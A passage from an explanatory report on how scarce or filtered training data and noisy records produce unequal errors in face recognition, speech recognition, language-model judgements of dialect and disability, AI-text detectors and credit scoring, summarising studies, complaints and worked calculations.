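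A false match in a database search puts the people whose photographs are in the database at risk, and doesn't directly affect the person in the camera image. Those falsely matched are usually of the same race and sex as the suspect. The National Physical Laboratory estimated which groups the top false candidates would come from at a threshold of 0.7 if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests in England and Wales. Asian men would make up 27% of these candidates, though they account for about 7% of the arrests in the calculation. Black women would make up 9%, against 1% of arrests, and white men 29%, against 69%. With equal numbers of searches for every group, Black women's share would have been 37%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias.

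The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) that the technology is too dangerous for police to use, whether or not it is accurate.

### The replacement algorithm and the planned law

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and database. At thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found every volunteer and returned no false positives. When the laboratory lowered the threshold until 5% of searches for absent people returned a candidate, it found significant differences by age but reported none by ethnicity. At a very high threshold, however, the algorithm found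 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black volunteers.

A better algorithm can therefore remove most of the gap on these pictures, but the test does not show whether more varied training data made the difference. A perfect score also does not guarantee perfect results in use. By a standard statistical rule, if a test finds no errors among n people, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is nearly 3% for the 111 Black volunteers. Camera images are also harder to match than the volunteers' photographs.

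The police are still waiting for the new algorithm. Wilding and Boffey reported that the Home Office expected it to be in operation in 2026. In November 2026, the Home Office said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could begin to adopt it the following year. The Home Office also called the algorithm "without bias", but the laboratory's finding covered only a particular range of thresholds.

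Britain has no single law on police face recognition, but forces must comply with data protection, human rights and equality laws. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The government plans a specific law that would require independent testing for bias. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules.

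The proposals leave open who will control the threshold. A second written answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026), says that a chief constable now sets it for all forces and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. In March 2026 a letter from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), asked whether police would have to keep the new algorithm within the settings that showed no bias. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test had said that the initial settings would draw on the laboratory's evidence, but that the police could consider later changes as a matter of operational policy. Unless the new law restricts those changes, the police could again lower the threshold to get more leads.

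## Language, accent and dialect

Linguists can describe exactly many of the differences in how groups speak and write. People who speak African American English, for example, often drop the last consonant of "test" and leave out the verb in sentences such as "She happy." These features follow regular patterns, and speakers leave out "is" only where standard English would allow a contraction such as "she's". A system trained mostly on standard American English can apply much of what it has learned to African American English, but it tends to make errors where the dialects differ. Language therefore meets Hardt's condition for a shortage of examples to cause errors, because the majority's pattern only partly carries over.

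African American English has more than 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Yet *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites an estimate that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections used to train language models. It is also scarce in major speech collections.

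### Black and white speakers in 2020

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words spoken, S the number the system replaces, D the number it leaves out and I the number it adds. Suppose someone says "We took the last test on Monday" and the system writes "We took the lass test Monday morning." It has replaced "last", left out "on" and added "morning", so the rate is 3/7, or 43%. All words count equally, so leaving out "not" raises the rate no more than leaving out "the".

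Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and the ratio was similar for all five systems. Error rates above 50%, which make a transcript much less useful, occurred in 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

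Speech recognition systems of that time generally had an acoustic model, which learned from recordings how words sound, and a language model, which learned from text which words tend to follow each other. Koenecke and colleagues looked in both models for the cause of the gap between Black and white speakers. Vocabulary could not explain it, since the vocabulary of Google's system included at least 98.7% of the words the Black speakers used and 98.6% of those the white speakers used. To test word order and grammar, they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in a text, so text with lower perplexity is easier to predict. GPT-2, a public language model, had a perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', so the Black speakers should have been slightly easier to transcribe.

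"Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition" compared how five speech recognition systems transcribed 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, such as "and then a lot of the". The average error rate was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Because the words were the same, the difference had to come from pronunciation and rhythm, or from the recordings. The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, and the interviews in one Black community were on cassette tape. But the Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few features of African American Vernacular English, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites. This suggests that the systems had trouble with the dialect rather than with Black speakers in general.

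The test did not fully rule out grammar as a cause of the gap. GPT-2 was much worse at predicting "he a pastor" than "he's a pastor", with a perplexity of 305 against 67. The Black speakers' overall perplexity was lower, probably in part because they used fewer different words. Koenecke and colleagues said the likely cause of the gap was too little training audio from Black speakers, but they did not test this by retraining a system with more of it.

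### What newer systems have changed

Mojarad and Tang tested five speech models on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers and found that a missing "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while a dropped consonant mainly affected recognition of the word it belonged to. When both occurred together, their effects added up but did not measurably compound. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

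Gaps for other accents have also persisted. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared standard American or British English with the accent that had the highest error rate. Averaged over all systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap fell significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it widened again with each of the latest releases.

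Some newer systems were much worse than older ones. On one set of simple sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 percentage points higher with Meta's MMS than with the version of OpenAI's Whisper released before it. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, which it could do without including Ugandan English. Developers may also have missed such failures because they considered a range of accents in only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports.

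These results are worst cases by design, and they compare products from different companies, so they do not show that any one product got worse. The recordings also do not include African American English. Still, the results give less reason to expect that larger datasets alone will close the gaps, since a developer can multiply the total amount of data while adding hardly any from a particular group.

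Adding recordings of underrepresented dialects may not be enough to make a system work equally well for everyone. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish by Lonergan and colleagues, in which a system trained on equal amounts of each dialect still worked better for some dialects than others. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reviews a study from the Pacific Northwest that found the fewest errors for white speakers, followed by speakers of African American English, Yakama English (the English of a Native American nation) and Chicano English. A developer would therefore have to decide how much data each variety needs, and also consider people whose speech differs because of a disability.

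### Marking the answers of English learners

Written language can cause similar errors. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, human markers gave top marks to a smaller share of English learners than of other students on five questions in the California science test. An automated marker widened this gap by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the question.

One explanation is that the system treats fluent phrasing as evidence of scientific knowledge. Learners' answers differ in style from other students' answers, so style can act as a proxy for being a learner. Given one answer by a learner and one by another student with the same mark, a model could identify the learner's about 80% of the time.

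The researchers trained the system on about 1,400 answers per question. Judging by the proportions in the full data, only about 5 to 26 of these were top answers by learners. The researchers then added 20 more, which were either real answers, copies of learners' answers already in the data, or other students' best answers rewritten in the style of learners by GPT-4o, a language model. A second model removed unconvincing rewrites. The table shows how many percentage points the system added to the gap in top marks, averaged over ten runs.

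| Question | Nothing added | 20 real answers | 20 rewritten answers | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | −0.14 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 0.50 | 1.19 |

Twenty real answers seem to have helped on the first three questions and made little difference on the other two. The results varied so much between runs that only the larger changes are reliable. Rewritten answers did at least as well as real ones on most questions, perhaps because they combined a learner's style with the content that earns full marks. Overall accuracy hardly changed. This is fairly good evidence for premise 4 when a group has almost no examples, but it comes from small training sets and from BERT, an old language model. It also depends on the human marks being correct, and markers may themselves confuse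 poor English with poor science.

### Prejudice against a dialect

A system can process every word of a dialect correctly and still rate its speakers as less intelligent. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, looked for such prejudice by giving language models pairs of tweets with the same meaning. One might begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". The models had to complete a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be", and nothing in it mentioned race. The researchers compared how likely the models were to choose each word:

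association with the dialect = average of log [P(word | dialect text) / P(word | standard text)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the dialect text and 1% after the standard text, the result is log 2, or about 0.69. Zero means the dialect makes no difference.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models associated standard English more with jobs such as professor, economist and psychologist, and African American English more with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English users and 22.8% of standard English users. These figures combine texts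 that were matched in meaning with tweets that were not, so differences in topic may have contributed, although the researchers report consistent results for both kinds of text.

Poor understanding of the dialect is unlikely to explain the prejudice, because larger models predicted text in the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not account for the results. When a prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant", so tests that mention race would have missed the problem.

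Newer models show the same bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations. All 19 rated writers of African American English as less educated and less employable, and the difference in employability was statistically significant for 14. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found significant bias in 117 of the 120 combinations it tested in a decision task, so the problem extends beyond English and race.

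Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias was generally larger when a model saw both versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about half. This is relevant to hiring because an employer who uses a model to rank applicants is asking it to compare them. However, the study used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues, so it confirms their result for new models but not for new texts, and tweets are unlike most job applications.

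### Why more dialect text might not help

More training text in a dialect should help a model understand it, but a model that recognizes the dialect more easily can also more reliably apply the associations with its speakers found in that data. Ceccon and colleagues found that strong proxies for group membership let false labels harm a particular group, and dialect could do the same. This is an inference, because Hofmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes but did not vary the amount of dialect in the training data.

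The effect of additional text also depends heavily on what it contains. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the web includes parodies of African American English, and more of those would strengthen the stereotypes. Ordinary writing by people who speak the dialect might weaken them, but other parts of the training process may remove that writing or reduce its effect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that quality filters remove a disproportionate share of such text. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during later training, also often give standard English higher scores.

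Correcting the judgements directly has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the bias shrank for about half the traits, but some gaps grew. When it compared tweets side by side, the results were inconsistent.

All six models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* favoured standard English when continuing a text, even one that began in African American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of them favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". A person who wants help with a message may therefore get it back in a different dialect. The researchers reduced this tendency without retraining the models by adjusting their internal signals as they ran, which worked about twice as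 well as the best alternative tested.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Schools and journals use detectors to find text written by AI. Many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, because language models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which also makes their text predictable.

In a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues, seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but hardly any essays by American eighth-graders (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). One detector flagged nearly 98% of the non-native essays (*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, 2025). The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, but word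 choice was at least part of the cause. The detectors flagged far fewer of the non-native essays after the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, and more of the American essays after the researchers simplified them.

A shortage of non-native essays in training data doesn't explain this well. A detector that only applies a threshold to perplexity learns little from examples, except perhaps where to set the threshold. The problem is that predictability is a less reliable sign of machine authorship for some writers than for others, which Suresh and Guttag call measurement bias. Additional non-native writing might be more useful for detectors trained on labelled human and AI texts.

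Later evidence is less uniform. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts that Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after native speakers had edited them. For unedited texts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Editing lowered the rate from 16.7% to 7.6% for one detector but raised it from 25.2% to 31.6% for another, so polishing the English does not reliably protect writers from false positives.

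The study shows that many detectors are unreliable for non-native writers, but it can't show that they are less reliable for them than for native writers, because it included no native writers for comparison. The manuscripts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers.

### Where the errors reach decisions

The best-documented harm to users concerns everyday voice technology. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors made African American users feel "othered". Many also changed the way they spoke so that the technology would understand them. This takes effort and can hide the fault from developers who count only successful commands.

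The harm in job interviews is an inference. Koenecke and colleagues warned that employers might use speech recognition to evaluate candidates automatically, but did not study any employer. A transcript with a third of its words wrong could make a good answer look incoherent. Whether such errors lead to a rejection depends on how the employer scores the transcript and whether somebody listens to the recording. Hofmann and colleagues said employers may already feed applicants' social media posts to language models. Their experiments show that the models' judgements are biased, but not that an employer has rejected someone because of those judgements. Tests that change only the name on a résumé examine a different signal of race from dialect.

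The technology publication Built In reports that doctors dictate clinical notes to speech recognition software and that court reporters use it to produce records of depositions and trials. In dictation, the doctor's accent matters more than the patient's. If the system drops "no" from "no chest pain", it makes only one error in three words but reverses the meaning. Such errors have plausibly led to wrong treatment more often for minority patients, but this is an inference.

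In court, transcription software should be compared with human transcribers. Hofmann and colleagues cite evidence that people in the criminal justice system already mistranscribe or misunderstand speakers of African American English. Automation could therefore make transcripts of these speakers worse or better, and researchers cannot tell which from the word error rate alone. They would need to have people and software transcribe the same testimony, then count the errors that change its meaning.

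## Disability and sexual orientation in data that rarely record them

Most datasets do not record sexual orientation or disability, so researchers can seldom compare a system's errors for gay or disabled people with its errors for others, the way they can for Black and white speakers when each speaker's race is recorded. Disabled people may also have little in common with one another. A blind person, a wheelchair user and someone with dyslexia may share nothing that helps a system make predictions about them, so a dataset can include thousands of disabled people but hardly anyone who resembles a given disabled person.

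### Errors about a group that nobody can count

As Hardt's example of user names showed, a low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. There is a limit to how high. If a system is wrong about a share e of all its users, and a group makes up a share s of them, then

error rate in the group ≤ e / s

A system with an overall error rate of 4% would be wrong about 80% of its gay users if they made up 5% of all users and every error fell on them. A developer who did not know which users were gay would not see this disparity.

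Partial records can leave a system's error rate for a group very uncertain. Suppose half of a clinic's gay patients have told their doctor about their orientation, and a system is wrong about 10% of that half. The other half could have any error rate, so the rate for all gay patients is between 5% and 55%. The extremes are unlikely, but the two halves probably differ, since patients who trust a doctor enough to share their orientation may also visit more often and have fuller records.

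Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, give several reasons why data on sexual orientation are missing. Survey designers may not think to ask. Asking may be illegal or endanger those who answer. Orientation can also change over a lifetime and mean different things in different cultures, so fixed categories may describe some people badly even in carefully collected data. Most methods for making systems fairer assume that the developer knows who belongs to which group, and Tomasev and colleagues argue that they are often unsuitable here.

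A system can discriminate on a trait that its data does not record. Tomasev and colleagues cite research in which human graders gave lower scores to résumés containing items associated with gay or transgender people. A model trained on these biased labels can learn to penalize the same items, which act as proxies for the unrecorded trait.

Publishers of medical data often remove sexual orientation, HIV status and drug use so that nobody can identify the patients. A system then has less information to predict from, and its developers cannot check whether it works less well for gay patients. One system that predicted who would contract HIV, so that doctors could offer preventive drugs, found 38.6% of future cases. In the validation data, it found 46.4% of the cases among men and none among women. Researchers could see that gap because the records included sex. They would have missed an equally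 large gap between gay and straight patients if the records had left out orientation.

Some training methods are meant to protect groups that the developer cannot identify by giving extra weight to the people the system serves worst, as Hashimoto and colleagues did with dialects. But the system may make its largest errors on people whose records are wrong or whose outcomes are simply hard to predict, and the developer still cannot tell whether gay users have benefited.

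### A group made up of outliers

In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), Trewin, then an accessibility researcher at IBM, argued that fairness methods designed for race, sex and age would often fail disabled people. The main difficulty is that disabilities differ in kind and severity, change over time and often occur together. Trewin did not think small numbers alone explained the problem, since about one American in five has some form of disability.

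Suppose a dataset of 10,000 people includes 2,000 disabled people, spread evenly across 20 kinds of impairment and three levels of severity. Each of the 60 combinations then has about 33 people, and another 1,000 disabled people would add only about 17 to each. Developers may also delete unusual records as noise, and they tend to prefer simple models, which ignore rare patterns.

Treating disabled people as one group can make the problem worse, as the shared cutoff did in the hospital example. Suppose half of disabled applicants need 20 extra minutes on an online test and the other half need none. A model whose data records only whether someone is disabled would learn to allow all of them the average, 10 minutes, which is too little for half of them and unnecessary for the rest.

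Trewin gives the example of a system that picks 20 of 1,000 job applicants for interview. Fifty of the applicants are disabled, and five of those use a screen reader or magnifier. The online test works badly with both. Hiding disability from the system does not help these five, because their slow answers still count against them. Requiring equal selection rates would put one disabled person on the shortlist, but the system could meet that requirement while always rejecting the five.

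It would also be hard to detect. Even if the system chose at random, about 90% of shortlists would include none of the five. An auditor would have to see about 30 shortlists in a row without a screen-reader or magnifier user before the probability of this happening by chance fell below 5%. For rarer disabilities, it would take many more.

Trewin suggested that "individual fairness", which requires a system to treat similar people similarly, might work better in such cases. An auditor can compare two applicants with the same knowledge and experience without knowing whether either is disabled. Someone still has to decide what counts as similar, and a measure that includes the time taken on the test would bring back the original problem.

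The argument is persuasive for systems that process how a person speaks, moves or responds, though Trewin offered no experiment to support it. The contrast with race and sex is also partly a matter of degree, since those groups are varied too and shrink quickly when researchers divide people by both at once. Group methods can still work for disabled people who share the relevant difference. A 2023 study of a real hiring assessment, using data on 400,000 people, compared candidates who used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who did not. It found that the methods used to reduce bias were effective, according to a summary in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024). The employer's test already accommodated these candidates' needs, so the result may not extend to rarer disabilities or to candidates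 who never asked for help.

Trewin calls representative data an essential step and recommends gathering examples from the disability groups that a system is most likely to fail, but argues that there will always be people whom the examples do not cover. In *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, Binns and Kirkham (2021) also argue that disability needs a separate approach, because discrimination and data protection law apply to it differently.

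### Résumés that mention a disability

A language model that screens CVs may never process an unusual voice or response time, but the word "deaf" can affect its output. Glazko and colleagues tested this with the real CV of a disabled graduate student on their team and a real vacancy for a student researcher at a large software company. One version of the CV left out everything related to disability. The other added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organization, all connected with a disability. GPT-4 ranked each pair ten times. The longer CV contained more achievements, so it should have come first every time.

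| Disability mentioned | Ranked first by GPT-4 | Ranked first by customized GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| **All** | **15 of 60** | **37 of 60** |

Extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower the ranking in further tests, so the model was not just penalizing longer CVs. The model's explanations also contained plain mistakes. It described the candidate with the autism award as having less leadership experience, although the award was for leadership, and it often assumed the candidate's research was about disability. Such explanations may not reveal why a model made its choice, but a recruiter could believe them.

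The customized version had written instructions about disability and inclusion but no additional examples of disabled applicants, so the improvement did not come from better representation in the data. The improvement was also uneven, with no gain for depression.

Ranking the same pair of CVs ten times shows how consistent a model is about one candidate and one job, but it shows little about how the model would rank other candidates. GPT-4 also ranked one CV above an identical copy in three of ten trials. *Beyond the Name* (2026) warns that audits of language models can mistake this kind of arbitrary preference for prejudice, for example when a model favors whichever résumé comes first.

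Later experiments have been much larger. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, asked five models to choose among three candidates with the same name, sex, race and qualifications, listed in random order. One candidate declared a disability, one declared none and one declined to answer. Over about 102,000 trials in 16 occupations, every model chose the candidate without a disability most often. Two models preferred candidates who declined to answer over those who declared a disability, but GPT-4o mini chose candidates who declined least often.

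A forced choice between identical candidates exaggerates small preferences, because the model has nothing else to go on. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, used candidates who also differed in education, skills and experience. They gave 29 models 70,800 pairs each, covering 177 occupations, and estimated the weight of each trait separately:

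log [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = β × (disability of A − disability of B) + effects of qualifications, race, sex and order

The disability variable is 1 for a candidate who reports a disability and 0 otherwise. For models with the usual training to follow instructions and human norms, its coefficient β was −0.066. The odds of choosing the disabled candidate over an otherwise identical one are then e^(−0.066), or about 0.94 to 1, so the models would choose that candidate 48% of the time instead of 50%. This is an average, and some models favoured disabled candidates. On average, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

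Human employers appear to discriminate against disabled applicants more than the models do. In a review of field experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses, while the models showed a 6% penalty. The comparison is loose, because the employers were answering applications and the models were choosing between two résumés with a standard block of personal details. Still, it suggests that a model could reduce discrimination in some workplaces even though it is biased itself.

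Wang and colleagues also suggest that underrepresentation may help explain the disability penalty. Instruction training increased the penalty by 152% in ten comparisons of models before and after that training. The researchers examined 110,295 safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider among examples containing arguments for a group's equality, where disability appeared 40% less often than race and 34% less often than gender.

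This is weak evidence for the first two premises. It compares only three groups in one part of one family's data, and the groups differ in many other ways. If such examples give a group an advantage, having a third fewer should shrink that advantage, and it is not obvious why it would produce a penalty. The penalty was also larger in occupations that employ more disabled people. Retraining a model with more examples about disability would be a much better test.

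Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, had six models write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers and found at least one harmful remark in 99.7% of those about disabled candidates. They define harm broadly. For example, they count the remark that disabled people can be as productive as anyone else with the right tools, which they say presents technology as a cure. The figure measures how models talk about disabled candidates, not how often they reject them.

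### Deaf speakers and video interviews

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who worked for the financial software company Intuit. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. had earned a bonus every year, and a manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion. Intuit required a video interview on HireVue's platform. D.K. asked for captions written by a person. Intuit told her the software had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her, and she later received feedback telling her to "practice active listening".

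The complaint alleges that HireVue's software probably transcribed D.K.'s speech badly and scored her lower as a result. It cites a 2024 study in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, roughly ten times their usual error rate. D.K. also alleges that Intuit already knew of the problem. She says Intuit's own software had mistranscribed her customer calls and marked her down for departing from scripts, and the company responded by moving her to written chats.

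Both companies deny the claims. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment", and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right, its speech recognition cannot be the reason D.K. was denied the promotion, although the missing captions could still have put her at a disadvantage. The complaint's claim that software produced the feedback is an inference from the email's return address and generic wording. Intuit's records of how it scored the interview should show whether that claim is correct.

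A shortage of examples is a plausible cause of speech recognition's poor performance for deaf speakers. Trewin recommended collecting recordings from deaf speakers and building a separate model for them if these recordings made a general system worse for others. The number of recordings needed depends on how much deaf speakers' speech varies.

More data would not solve every problem with automated interviews. In a complaint to California's civil rights agency, the ACLU (2026) alleges that Emotify, a test sold by Criteria Corporation, may screen out autistic applicants. Candidates match pictures of faces to emotions, a task the ACLU says closely resembles a clinical test for autism. If a job does not require reading emotions from faces, testing applicants on it is unfair even if the test is accurate and many autistic people took part in its development.

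### Text that filters remove

Some minorities are scarce in training data because developers remove what those groups write. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a collection of web pages used to train several early language models, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. C4's creators deleted every page that contained any word from a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. This filter could remove a page of health advice for gay men because it contained one anatomical term.

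The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages, cutting the collection from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the text. The deleted pages were about three times as long as those kept, probably because a longer page has more chances to include a listed word. Dodge and colleagues found that the list disproportionately removed writing by and about minorities, including text in African American English and discussions of LGBT people.

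More sophisticated filters can make similar mistakes. Research cited by Tomasev and colleagues found that one abuse-detection tool rated drag queens' posts about as offensive as those of white supremacists and associated the words "gay", "lesbian" and "queer" with abuse. A developer who cleaned training text with such a tool would remove many ordinary conversations among gay people.

Filtering is therefore a proven cause of underrepresentation, but how much it harms gay users is not established. Dodge and colleagues published C4 with and without the list, so researchers could train a model on each version and compare the errors. Restoring the filtered text may also bring back abuse. As with writing in dialect, the content of the text matters as well as its quantity. In C4, 73% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 66% near "Arab", and a question-answering model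 showed a bias in the same direction. There was also much less text near "Arab", so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the text's tone from that of its quantity.

### Whether to record the trait

Most of the evidence in these cases comes from invented candidates or disputed allegations. The assessment taken by 400,000 people is a rare exception, possible because the records showed who had used an accommodation. Without such records, discrimination is hard for applicants to prove and equally hard for an employer to disprove. D.K.'s complaint had to rely on general research about deaf speech because it had no error rates for deaf applicants on the platform itself. The need for such evidence is the strongest practical reason to ask people about disability and orientation.

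Asking people about disability or sexual orientation can hurt those who answer. Trewin cites a field experiment in which applicants who mentioned a disability received 26% fewer positive responses from employers, even though the disability was unlikely to affect their work. Trewin also reports that ACT, an American testing organization, passed information about students' disabilities to colleges and sold it to others. The danger can be far greater for gay people in countries that punish homosexuality. Authorities in many of these countries already use social media and dating apps to find or entrap people, and they could also use a list made to check for fairness.

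Keeping a trait out of the data protects people only partly, because others can try to infer it. In 2017 researchers at Stanford trained a system on 35,326 pictures of faces to guess people's sexual orientation and reported high accuracy. Critics have since found serious flaws in the work, but Tomasev and colleagues think records of online behaviour could make accurate guesses possible.

Auditors could use the same kind of guess to look for bias, and some researchers have tried to identify gay patients from doctors' notes in order to assess their care. This risks outing patients and can measure bias badly. Suppose 3% of patients are gay and a system correctly classifies 90% of gay patients and 90% of straight ones. It would label 124 of 1,000 patients as gay, but 97 of those 124 would be straight. If a diagnostic tool were wrong about 20% of gay patients and 10% of straight ones, the error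 rates of the two labelled groups would differ by about 2 percentage points instead of 10.

Employers can reduce the risk by withholding applicants' answers from the system that makes the decision. Kamruzzaman and Kim's results are a good reason to do so, since a model cannot penalize applicants for answers it never receives. This would not have helped the student in Glazko's experiment, whose awards revealed the disability. Such applicants can delete the awards, but they then lose evidence of their achievements.

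Auditors can also test a system without asking its users anything. Wang and colleagues measured the disability penalty in 29 models with invented résumés, so no real person had to disclose a disability. This approach works for testing how a model responds to a word, but testing how well software understands deaf speech requires recordings of deaf people. A developer could pay volunteers to make them, ask for their consent and keep the recordings apart from any job application.

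## Credit scoring and thin financial records

A credit score predicts whether someone will fall behind on a loan. In the United States, scoring models use files from companies called credit bureaus, which record each borrower's past loans, card balances and missed payments. Some files cover thirty years of borrowing, while others contain a single credit card. Lenders call a file with little in it "thin". A person with a thin file is still one example in the training data, so counting people by group would not reveal how little information the file contains.

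Thin files are more common among minorities. Immigrants usually start with an empty file, because American bureaus rarely have their foreign records. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Credit Scores and Length of Credit History* (2025) matched credit records to a national survey and found large racial gaps in the length of people's credit histories. Black consumers were less likely to build a history by sharing an account or becoming an authorized user of someone else's card.

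A single mistake also counts for more in a thin file. One missed payment is 5% of a record of 20 payments but only 0.2% of a record of 500. Stanford's artificial intelligence institute, HAI, notes that one late payment from many years ago can do outsized damage to the score of someone with a thin file.

### Two equally reliable applicants

Suppose a lender rates applicants on a scale where higher means safer, and lends to anyone it estimates at 670 or above. Two applicants both have a true reliability of 700, and both of their files point to 700. One file is thick and the other is thin. The lender cannot take either file at face value, because a good record may partly reflect luck. Its best estimate combines the file with the average for similar applicants, which is 620 here:

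estimate = w × (rating suggested by the file) + (1 − w) × (average of similar applicants)

w = V / (V + N)

V is the variance of true reliability among these applicants, and N is the variance of the errors in the file. If an applicant's true reliability typically differs from the average by 50 points, V is 2,500. If a thick file is typically wrong by 25 points, N is 625 and w is 0.8. For a thin file that is typically wrong by 50 points, N rises to 2,500 and w falls to 0.5.

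- Thick file: 0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 620 = 684, and the lender approves the loan.
- Thin file: 0.5 × 700 + 0.5 × 620 = 660, and the lender refuses it.

To get a loan, an applicant with a thin file and a true reliability of 700 would need a record that indicates a reliability of 720. If the errors follow a bell curve, the lender approves 76% of applicants with thick files whose true reliability is 700, but only 34% of equally reliable applicants with thin files. This gap appears even though the lender's calculations are correct. The error is noise in Chen and colleagues' sense, so training the model on more people would not reduce it.

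### How noisy American credit scores are

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured this problem in the US mortgage market. They linked the credit files of 50 million anonymous consumers to property records and marketing data, and inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. They then checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants.

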